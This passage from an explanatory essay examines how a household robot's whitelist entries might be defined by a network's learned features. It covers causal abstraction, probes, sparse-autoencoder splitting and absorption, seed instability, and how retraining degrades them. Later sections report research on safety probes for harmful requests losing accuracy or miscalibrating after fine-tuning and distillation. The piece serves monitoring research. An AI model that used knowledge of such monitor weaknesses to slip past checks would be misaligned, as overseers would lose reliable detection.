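The method also cannot return "none of these". Each column of φ must add up to 1, so every new state gets an old counterpart, even if the match is poor. Engineers could look for poor matches by checking how much each state adds to the total divergence, but they would have to decide how much is too much.

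The search found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves even though better ones exist. Ten runs are feasible for a corridor, but even storing the map would be difficult for a household. A model with 30 yes-or-no properties has about a billion states, and if the new model adds one more property, φ has about two billion billion entries. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it was not computationally tractable for large ontologies. He hoped it would prompt others to find better methods.

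### Causal abstraction

Researchers on causal abstraction have since studied the closely related problem of relating a detailed causal model to a coarser one. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) treats the search for a map between two fully specified models as an optimisation problem, much as de Blanc did. Felekis (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, presents a method that learns the map from observations and experiments without assuming complete knowledge of the models. The amount of computation required is still an obstacle. According to *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023), the number of comparisons needed to evaluate one map grows in the basic case as 2²ⁿ for n variables, which is over a million for ten variables, though the structure of the models can reduce it.

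The main addition is a stricter test. In the corridor, the two models had to agree about what the agent would sense and what its own actions would do. Causal abstraction also requires them to agree about interventions, in which an experimenter reaches into a model and sets one of its variables regardless of what would normally cause it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the general theory. Let L be the detailed model and H the coarse one. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω does the same for interventions. For every intervention i that ω covers, the maps must satisfy

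τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i).

Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out in the coarse model. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) points out that a map alone doesn't guarantee this, so researchers measure the remaining error.

For the household robot, H could be the old model, with a variable for "packaging", and L the new neural network. An engineer shows the network a carton and records the part of its activity that seems to represent packaging. She then shows it a jar of jam and replaces the same part of its activity with the recording. The old model predicts that a robot that mistakes the jar for packaging will plan to discard it. If the new network plans to discard the jar, and also behaves as the old model predicts for nearly all other pairs of objects,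 the engineer has evidence that she has found the new counterpart of "packaging". The proportion of successful swaps is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

A category seldom has dedicated neurons, so the engineer uses an alignment map, which rewrites the network's activity in new coordinates without losing information. She swaps some of the new coordinates and then converts the result back to the original ones.

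Retraining can rearrange these coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies which rearrangements are always safe when each category has its own block of coordinates. An update can reversibly scramble the coordinates within a block, or move them to other positions, without breaking any causal abstraction built on the blocks, as long as the engineers also update their record of which coordinates belong to which category. Any other rearrangement breaks at least one such abstraction, though not necessarily one the engineers care about. In the paper's small synthetic experiment, interventions transferred between independently trained networks had approximately the same effects.

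Their example of an unsafe rearrangement can be adapted to the robot. Suppose the old model has one coordinate for "packaging" and one for "full", each either 0 or 1. The new model keeps "full" but replaces "packaging" with a coordinate that is 1 when exactly one of the two is true. An engineer can still calculate "packaging" from the two new coordinates together, so no information is lost, but neither coordinate represents it alone. An empty carton and a full jar of jam now both have a 1 where "packaging" used to be, so an interpreter that still read that coordinate as "packaging" would let the robot throw out the jam. To set "packaging" to 0, the engineer would have to copy the current value of "full" into the new coordinate.

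### Maps that can match anything

Most researchers restrict the alignment map to linear functions such as rotations, on the hypothesis that networks represent features in linear subspaces of their activity. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and there is evidence that networks encode some features in other ways. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, the test becomes almost worthless. For any network and any algorithm that performs the same task, some map makes them match perfectly, provided that:

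- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital pictures are;
- the network never gives two different inputs the same activity in any layer;
- some pattern of activity in each layer leads to each possible output;
- the steps of the algorithm fit into the network's layers in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces a unique pattern of activity in the network, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from that pattern and then put the network into whatever state produces the algorithm's answer. In that case the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only stores the input.

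Unlike the theorem, the experiments included networks that couldn't do the task. The researchers gave language models sentences to complete. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The researchers then tried to match the models to a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names. A flexible map gave a perfect match even for models with random weights. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's ability more closely.

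A flexible translator could therefore find whitelist entries such as "packaging" or "witches" in a model that has never learned to recognise either.

The same study suggests how to catch some of these false matches. When the researchers tested a map on names that were not in its training data, it failed. Engineers could likewise fit the translation on cartons and film, then test it on egg boxes and foil pouches. They could also fit a map of the same kind to an untrained copy of the network. If that map scores as well, the original score is no evidence that the new model has the category.

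Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which threatened to make it trivially true that a physical system carries out a given computation. They keep the permissive definition because an experimenter can use even a contrived map to control the network. But they deny that every match explains much, and argue that a good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. If she has learned the general rule, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map that relies on states foreign to how a system works is unlikely to extend to new cases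 in this way.

This seems the right standard for a whitelist, which exists to cover things that nobody has listed. But it doesn't provide a formula for choosing the map. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restrictions to vary by system and task, and see some reason to favour linear maps.

Linear maps have since turned out to be less safe than they looked. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched a language model for a rule that English doesn't have: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The model has a direction in its activity that separates masculine from feminine subjects, and an unrelated one that pushes the verb towards singular or plural. A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation joined the two, so that swapping the subject's gender changed the verb as though the model followed the invented rule.

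They found something similar in a more plausible case, carrying the one in two-digit addition. Their map appeared to locate the carried digit in a model that answers 99.1 per cent of such sums correctly. But the model still got 98.8 per cent right after they removed the two dimensions the map had found, compared with about 99.1 per cent after they removed two random dimensions. The model evidently didn't need the mapped dimensions much, although the researchers caution that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

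The robot's new network might have one direction that separates cardboard from glass and another that triggers discarding. A linear map could combine the two and pass the swap test for "packaging", even if the network never uses the cardboard direction to decide what to discard. An interpreter built on that match would count the cardboard boxes of old letters in the study as packaging. Engineers should therefore also remove the supposed counterpart of "packaging" and see whether the robot gets worse at telling packaging from other things. If it doesn't, they have probably found a way to steer the robot rather than the category the entry needs.

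## Defining entries by features a network has learned

The swap and removal tests look for "packaging" inside a network after someone has written the entry in other terms. An engineer could instead define the entry by the network's activity from the start, so that it permits whatever produces the right activity. This is attractive because nobody has a good rule for "packaging", and a rule such as "thin, light and hollow" would also permit the lampshades. A network that has learned from millions of pictures may already separate packaging from other things, even if no engineer can say how.

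The engineer can specify the right activity by measuring how close an object comes to approved examples, training a probe, or choosing a feature from a sparse autoencoder. All three methods are easier to judge while the network stays fixed, because the same camera picture then always produces the same activity. Retraining the network adds further problems.

### Distance to approved examples

TurnTrout's post on whitelisting also sketched a version without object classes. It represents each object as a point z in a latent space, whose coordinates are numbers that the network computes from what the camera sees. By default, any movement in this space counts as undesirable. From examples of acceptable changes, the agent records where each object started and where it ended up. It then scores a new change, from z₁ to z₂, by its distance from the nearest recorded one:

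Dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = min [d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end)].

The minimum runs over all the recorded changes, and d is the straight-line distance. TurnTrout suggests picturing each recorded change as a one-way wormhole. The length of a new change is then the distance to the entrance plus the distance from the exit.

Suppose the latent space has only two dimensions and the householder has approved two changes. A carton went from (0, 0) to (10, 0) when the robot discarded it, and a sheet of film went from (0, 8) to (10, 8). TurnTrout's agent would receive a penalty based on the score, but a yes-or-no entry needs a threshold, say 3.

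| Change | From | To | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg box thrown out | (0, 1) | (10, 1) | 2 | Permitted |
| Box of letters thrown out | (0, 0.5) | (10, 0.5) | 1 | Permitted |
| Jar of jam thrown out | (3, 4) | (13, 4) | 10 | Refused |
| Carton taken back out of the bin | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | 20 | Refused |
| Carton nudged with a foot | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 9 | Refused |

The robot is allowed to throw out the egg box even though nobody listed egg boxes, and it is not allowed to reverse an approved change. But the box of letters scores lower than the egg box, because it looks much like an empty carton from the outside. Any threshold that excludes the letters would also exclude the egg box.

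The formula rules out nudging a carton because it measures only routes through recorded changes. An engineer could also measure the direct distance from z₁ to z₂ and use the lower score. The nudge would then score 1, and the other verdicts would stay the same.

The scores also depend on the scale of each coordinate. If the network happened to use numbers twice as large for the second dimension, the egg box would score 4 and the robot would leave it in the kitchen. A real latent space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and most of them are probably unrelated to whether the householder wants to keep something.

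TurnTrout thought it reasonable that nearby points in a well-constructed latent space would correspond to similar objects, but he wanted this investigated further. The method still assumes that the space captures most of the side effects that matter, which he considered a slightly weaker assumption than the one behind his whitelist of classes. He saw no sensible way to represent the hard drive wiped by a magnet, even in a latent space.

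### Probes

A probe can learn which dimensions matter. The usual kind is linear: it multiplies each number in the network's activity a by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. If those examples include both full and empty boxes, and the network's activity carries any trace of fullness, the probe can give that trace a large weight, whereas the distance rule would treat it as one dimension among thousands.

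However, the probe needs examples of both packaging and non-packaging. The householder refused none of the 200 items, so somebody has to supply the non-packaging examples. As in the burrito problem, the probe may then admit any hazard missing from those examples.

A perfect score on the training examples is weak evidence that the probe has found the category. When the activity consists of thousands of numbers and the engineer has only a few hundred examples, some set of weights will almost always separate the two groups, even with shuffled labels. As with the translation maps, the engineer has to test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on.

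A linear probe also admits things unlike the approved examples. Suppose training in the two-dimensional space produces a probe whose total is 3 − 2x, where x is the first coordinate. The carton at (0, 0) gets a probability of 0.95, and the jam at (3, 4) gets 0.05. An unfamiliar object at (−5, 0) gets more than 0.99999, though it is as far from the carton as the jam is. The probability keeps rising as an object moves away from the boundary on the permitted side. The distance rule would exclude this object because its starting point alone is 5 away from the nearest approved one.

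### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder finds features without any labels. The engineer could have looked for a single neuron that responds to packaging, but neurons often respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, therefore trained an autoencoder to rewrite a network's activity x as a sum of features:

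x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ.

A dictionary is a set of features, where each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ(x) that depends on the input. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength, λΣfᵢ(x), so most features have a strength of zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues recorded the activity of a language model with one layer of 512 neurons on 8 billion data points, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

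An engineer then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. If feature 20,311 seems to respond to packaging, the entry can permit whatever makes f₂₀₃₁₁(x) greater than zero. In this design, a feature's strength is a weighted sum of the network's activity, set to zero if negative, so each feature is in effect a linear probe trained without labelled examples. It also shares the probe's weakness with objects very unlike familiar ones.

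The method can reveal distinctions that nobody thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, they found three such features. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits, and they worked out that the third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. A probe would have found this third category only if someone had already labelled examples of it. A feature that responds to former chemical containers could similarly draw attention to a hazard that the householder never mentioned.

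Looking at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly is a poor test of an entry, though, because it may show that the feature responds to the right things but can't show which ones it misses. Researchers measure false admissions by precision, the share of admitted things that belong to the category, and false exclusions by recall, the share of things in the category that the feature admits. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) scores each learned feature on both measures, using artificial data that contain 16,384 known features.

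Many studies combine precision P and recall R in the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, but a whitelist should not weight them equally. A feature with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.69 has an F1 score of 0.81, and so does a feature with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.99. If the entry permits an AI to discard packaging, the first feature would miss almost a third of the packaging, while almost a third of the items the second admitted would be things to keep.

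### Splitting as the dictionary grows

The number of features an engineer asks for affects what each one covers. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 they found many more. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. An entry that permitted "the" would have to name all of them.

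A small dictionary tends to cause false admissions. For the robot, it might contain one feature for containers of every kind, including full jars, and an entry that used that feature would admit the jam. A large dictionary tends to cause false exclusions. It might have separate features for brown cartons, white cartons and padded envelopes, and an entry that named only the first would exclude the other two.

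If features split cleanly, the engineer could solve the second problem by listing all the parts. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, and that the features in a smaller dictionary roughly summarise that set. The dictionary's size would then matter less. But they also noticed that features both split and merge as the dictionary grows. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for packaging and one for food, and a larger one has a feature for jam jars that combines parts of both. If the engineer lists this feature as a part of packaging, the robot may throw out full jars.

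Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary could be both complete and made of indivisible features. They trained eight dictionaries on the small language model GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and used two existing ones for Google's Gemma 2. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a new feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary had lacked the information it carried. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information already there, and the researchers could swap it in for its counterparts.

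Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller dictionary pointed in quite different directions. If a dictionary has no "packaging" feature, an engineer who picks the nearest substitute may permit something unrelated.

The features of larger dictionaries often turned out to be combinations of simpler components. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 components, on the directions of 49,152 features from GPT-2. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The 2,304 components accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so these breakdowns are far from exact. The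 engineer can still use them to look for accidental ingredients, such as a component for "things in the hall" in a packaging feature.

The researchers explain the combinations with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but describing a blue square takes two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature per coloured shape, which reduces the penalty. They consider such combinations undesirable for understanding a network, but combinations can be useful in a whitelist. A feature for "empty cardboard carton" gives a narrower permission than one for "cardboard" and excludes the box of letters. However, using combinations makes the list longer and leaves more gaps in it.

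Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. They studied only two language models and none of the largest dictionaries, and they are unsure whether an ideal set of features exists. An engineer who follows their advice has to judge the sizes by the householder's verdicts, because the autoencoder's training objective doesn't include those verdicts.

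### Absorption

Splitting is easy to see because the parts have recognisable meanings. It is harder to notice when a general feature keeps its apparent meaning but stops responding to some of the cases it seems to cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "feature absorption".

The researchers first produced the effect in a toy model with four known features. The most common was active in a quarter of the samples and the others in 5 per cent each. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. The researchers then changed one rare feature so that it occurred only together with the common one. The autoencoder's version of the common feature now stayed inactive whenever the rare one was present, so it missed a fifth of the samples containing the common feature. Its version of the rare feature had absorbed the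 common feature's direction.

The penalty on strength explains why. Suppose an egg box produces activity that is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "packaging" and one for "egg box". Two separate features would each need a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along the diagonal reproduces the same activity with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the packaging feature is inactive for egg boxes. Autoencoders that limit the number of active features create the same pressure, because one active feature counts less towards the limit than two. *C²R* (2026) proves a lemma to this effect for both kinds of constraint, in a model with two learned features.

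In the language model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature. When they removed the "short" feature's contribution, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Removing everything in that feature except the "starts with S" direction made no significant difference, so the "short" feature was supplying the first-letter information that the general feature supplied for other words.

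They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. To measure it, they divide the number of absorbed cases by the number that a probe classifies correctly. They consider the result an underestimate, partly because it ignores features that respond weakly. Larger and sparser autoencoders had more absorption. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, extends the measure to partial absorption. It describes features that might respond to 95 per cent of their cases and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent.

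For "discard packaging", absorption causes false exclusions. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main feature catches seven out of ten cases and other features cover the remaining three. An entry naming only the main feature would leave three items in ten on the floor. The householder would probably notice that egg boxes always stay behind, and the engineer could add the egg-box feature to the entry.

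A similar gap in the person feature would make the condition "provided no person is affected" wrongly admit actions that affect someone. Absorption needs a specific feature that takes over from the general one, and a household robot's dictionary is most likely to have specific features for the people the robot sees every day. The general feature could then be active for every visitor but inactive for the householder. Testing it on photographs of strangers wouldn't reveal the problem.

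Designers can partly control which error they get by choosing how sparse the autoencoder must be. Chanin and colleagues found that sparser autoencoders tended to learn first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while less sparse ones tended to have low precision and high recall. A manufacturer might therefore use a sparser autoencoder for permissions and a less sparse one for protective conditions. But the researchers warn against using their averages to pick a best level of sparsity, because the results vary from letter to letter. They also conclude that adjusting an autoencoder's size and sparsity won't remove absorption.

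### Attempts to prevent absorption

One remedy for feature splitting and absorption is to train the autoencoder differently. A penalty computed on each sample separately favours both problems, so *C²R* adds a penalty for inconsistency across samples. This is meant to make each feature cover a complete concept.

Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka autoencoders after the Russian dolls, require the first few features to reconstruct the activity on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. If the packaging feature is in the innermost group and the egg-box feature is further out, the innermost group can't rely on the egg-box feature, so it has to represent egg boxes with the packaging feature or not at all. The pressure remains between features in the same group. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which works with dictionaries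 of this kind, describes how a feature for numerical quantities may stop responding to dates and percentages once those have features of their own.

It is hard to predict from theory alone how often training will produce absorption. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 3,300 autoencoders trained on artificial data, with 20 random starts for each of 165 combinations of sparsity, dictionary size and nesting (the degree to which one feature occurred inside another). The paper discusses the possibility that trained autoencoders don't reach the optimum for which theory predicts merged features. A manufacturer therefore can't infer what its own dictionary contains from a proof about the best possible dictionary.

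Another approach is to fix a concept's place in the network during initial training, so that nobody has to search for it later. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* tests this on a small network that represents colours. Even with weak supervision, anchoring red to a chosen place affected how the network arranged the other colours, with related ones nearby. A manufacturer could try to reserve a direction for packaging in the same way, but "red" is a much simpler category, and someone would still have to supply the labels.

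### Different features from different random seeds

Two autoencoders trained on the same network and the same data can learn different features. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other, choosing the pairs that made the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once by comparing the weights that detect features and once by comparing the directions that rebuild the activity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same counterpart in both comparisons, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

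Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the language model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features. Larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, shared 30 per cent. The researchers then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia, making nine in all, and about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. Its assigned counterpart in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but a category as clear as the country names could appear with one seed but not another.

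How much this matters depends on the dictionary's design. Earlier studies had found that more than 90 per cent of features recurred in smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 that used a penalty on total feature strength. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that design than with one that keeps a fixed number of features active. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that features will recur; the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

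If the manufacturer keeps both the network and the autoencoder unchanged, the entry will keep classifying things the same way. But part of the boundary between permitted and forbidden things will still depend on an arbitrary random seed. With another seed, the packaging feature might have left out padded envelopes or included lampshades. If the manufacturer trains a new autoencoder for the same network, feature 20,311 will probably mean something else, so the entry has to be tied to one saved copy of the autoencoder.

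The manufacturer could also train nine dictionaries, find the packaging feature in each, and combine the results by vote. If every feature has a recall of 95 per cent and their misses are independent, all nine will detect only about 63 per cent of packaging, while at least five will detect nearly all of it. For a protective condition, one vote for "person" should be enough to stop the robot. Absorption probably makes the misses correlated, because the same pressure acts on every dictionary. And if some of the dictionaries have no separate feature for packaging, the engineer won't have nine features to combine.

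A newer result suggests that the disagreement between seeds comes partly from dividing up the same activity in different ways. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares 96 seeds and finds that individual unstable features rarely reappear, but the low-dimensional subspaces they span do. Similarly, if two surveyors drew differently angled grids over the same field, an entry defined by a region of the field could carry over from one map to the other, while one defined by a grid line wouldn't. For a whitelist, this favours using several seeds to find the relevant subspace and then training a probe inside it. The probe still needs the householder's examples, because the subspace doesn't determine what counts as packaging.

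### Choosing between a probe and a learned feature

Chanin and colleagues compared linear probes with autoencoder features at recognising first letters. For each of the 26 letters, they trained a probe and found the autoencoder feature whose direction was closest to the probe's. None of the Gemma autoencoders they tested matched the probes' F1 scores. When one feature wasn't enough, they trained a probe on the best two, three or more, up to 15. A jump in the score when a feature was added meant that the category had split between features. For L, the score rose sharply at two features because one covered capitals and the other small letters.

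This is good evidence for preferring a probe when an engineer has plenty of labels and expects familiar cases. But the test words came from the same vocabulary as the training words, so the comparison is less clear for unfamiliar objects, which the householder's entry must also cover. A probe can rely on incidental details of its training examples, such as the lighting in the hall, whereas the autoencoder formed its features without seeing the labels.

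A feature chosen for its fit to the labels may still match them by chance. If 131,072 features were each active at random half the time, about one of them would match any 17 labelled examples perfectly, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. With 200 examples, a perfect chance match would be extremely unlikely, but a probe with thousands of adjustable weights could still fit all 200. A single feature is therefore less likely than a probe to fit accidental patterns in the labels, though it may miss some cases because of absorption. The fairest test would again be to hold back whole kinds of object and see which method classifies them better.

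A probe may also read a property that the network represents but doesn't use. That would be a serious fault if the probe were meant to explain the network's behaviour. It matters less for an interpreter, which only has to give the right verdicts, though the engineer then has less reason to expect those verdicts to stay right in new situations.

For a permission, it seems safest to require that both a probe and the distance rule accept the object. The probe can exclude the box of letters if it has learned to detect fullness, and the distance rule can exclude the strange object that the probe accepts with near certainty. The robot could then use a sparse autoencoder to decide when to ask the householder. If an object passes both checks but strongly activates a feature that was inactive for all 200 approved items, such as one for chemical warning labels, the robot could show the householder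 the object and examples that usually activate the feature. Many new objects will activate at least one such feature, so the manufacturer would have to limit the questions to features that plausibly matter. An object that activates no new feature may still be unsafe, because the autoencoder's dictionary may have no feature for the hazard.

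## What retraining does to entries defined by learned features

Suppose a network represents each object by two numbers, with an empty carton at (4, 0) and a full jar of jam at (0, 4). An engineer defines "packaging" by the stored direction (1, 0). An object's score is its position along that direction, which here is its first number. The interpreter admits anything that scores above 3. The carton scores 4 and the jam scores 0.

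Retraining then rotates the space clockwise by a quarter turn, which puts the carton at (0, −4) and the jam at (4, 0). The distances between objects haven't changed, and if the next layer reverses the turn, the network gives the same outputs as before. But along the stored direction the carton now scores 0 and the jam scores 4, so the robot keeps the carton and throws out the jam. An entry defined by distance from an approved carton fails too, because the jam is now where the carton used to be.

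An engineer who knew the rotation R could also apply it to the stored direction w, since (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x for every object x. But usually nobody knows R, and real retraining does more than rotate. Smaller rotations do less harm. After a 30-degree rotation, the carton scores 3.46 and the jam 2, so both verdicts are still right. After 45 degrees, both score 2.83, and no threshold can separate them.

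### Small updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them unchanged to updated copies. Some updates only quantized the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Duan evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random member of the category higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

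Quantization had little effect on the probes, lowering the median AUC by about 0.006 at most. No probe fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan considered a probe unusable. LoRA fine-tuning lowered the median by about 0.04, but its effect was uneven. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 per cent of the tests and ended below 0.70 in 14 per cent. Fine-tuning a model that was already quantized did slightly more harm.

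The category mattered as much as the update. These figures cover all the updates together, including the harmless ones:

| What the probe detected | Median AUC before | Median change | Tests with a drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that sound similar | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
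| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |

A manufacturer therefore can't approve a whole whitelist after an update just because a few of its entries still work. AUC also understates the problem for a permission, which can allow very few false admissions. In Duan's tests of harmful-request probes, median AUC fell by only 0.024, but the median share of harmful requests caught at a 1 per cent false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

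The information mostly survived, since probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss. In a separate set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed it by realigning the new activity with the old, without labels. These results look much more like the rotated axes than like a category that has disappeared.

### Successors of the same base model

A larger change comes when a developer turns a base model into a chat model or a reasoning model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", that use the same alarming words. He then applied the probes unchanged to the developer's own chat version of each model and to a "distilled" version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples prepared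 with its reasoning model R1.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | On the distilled model | On the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 |

The probes lost almost no accuracy, although the direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In the two-number example, a rotation of that size moves the jam much closer to the carton's old position. But a real network has thousands of dimensions, and only movement along a probe's own weights affects it. If the rotation had moved the classes directly away from the probe, a turn of 30 degrees would have left cos 30°, or 87 per cent, of the separation it measured between them. The probes on the distilled models kept between 88 and 98 per cent, more in every case than this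 calculation predicts from the angle. Tsatsos concludes that the angle is a poor guide to how well a probe will work, and that auditors should measure the probe's accuracy on the new model directly.

These results agree with Duan's where the two studies overlap, even though distillation is a heavier intervention than LoRA. Tsatsos tested only one category, and he used the same collection of requests as Duan's most stable probe. Neither study gives a reason to expect "packaging" to behave like unsafe requests rather than like personal information.

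Tsatsos also found that false positives can rise after distillation even when AUC changes little. On a second collection of requests, the base probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless ones that sounded dangerous. With the same threshold, they flagged 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models, although their AUC had changed by no more than 0.042. The probes still ranked requests about as well as before, but the old threshold no longer worked. A whitelist entry requires a yes-or-no decision, so someone must reset its threshold even when its direction still works.

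Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding good answers, has affected probes less so far. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested four models trained this way, one for each base model, and found that probe AUC changed by at most 0.002. He points out that the training had barely changed these models, so the result is weak evidence about longer or more intensive training.

### Autoencoder features and steering directions

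Entries that name a single autoencoder feature look more fragile. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks and used an autoencoder trained on the original model to compare its activity before and after. After 2,000 examples of a logical inference task, the raw activity in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original (1 means the same direction), but the feature strengths had a similarity of only 0.557. In an early layer, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

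A likely reason is that these features have thresholds. If a feature switches on at 1, a small drop in raw activity from 1.05 to 0.95 turns it off, and an entry that permits whatever activates the feature no longer permits that case. Chopra measured overall similarity, not how well each feature still classified its cases, so some features may still classify them as before.

Good reconstruction after retraining doesn't show that an entry is still valid. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which an autoencoder trained on the base model Mistral-7B preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat model's performance, against 99.01 per cent for one trained on the chat model itself, though the same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model. He also cites a finding that old features stay relevant in chat models but become active in different patterns, which would break an entry.

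Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one autoencoder on pooled activity from a small Qwen model and its later versions, so they did not have to match features between dictionaries. Over 13 versions produced by reinforcement learning on mathematics, only about ten features changed much. Most of those that grew stronger concerned layout, such as breaks between steps. This is encouraging for an entry about packaging, but no one can train the dictionary until the later versions exist. A manufacturer who wrote an entry last year would have to find its feature again in each new dictionary.

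Steering directions, which engineers add to a network's activity to change its behaviour, also partly carry over between versions of a model. Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model, and its score for correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, close to the fully trained version's 17.5 per cent. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained on one Qwen or Llama model usually kept a worthwhile part of their benefit when used in a related base, chat or mathematical model. These results are weaker evidence for a whitelist than they may seem, because a direction can push a network towards an answer without marking the boundary of any category.

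*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) found that feature directions keep drifting after the features have acquired their meaning, and settle only late in training. If a robot keeps learning, an entry written halfway through training could therefore name a sensible feature and still become outdated as the feature's direction changes.

### New training runs

If the manufacturer trains a new network from scratch, the stored direction may have the wrong number of components for it. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B represents each word with 3,584 numbers per layer, while Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096. Even if the old and new networks use the same number, there is no reason to expect their axes to match.

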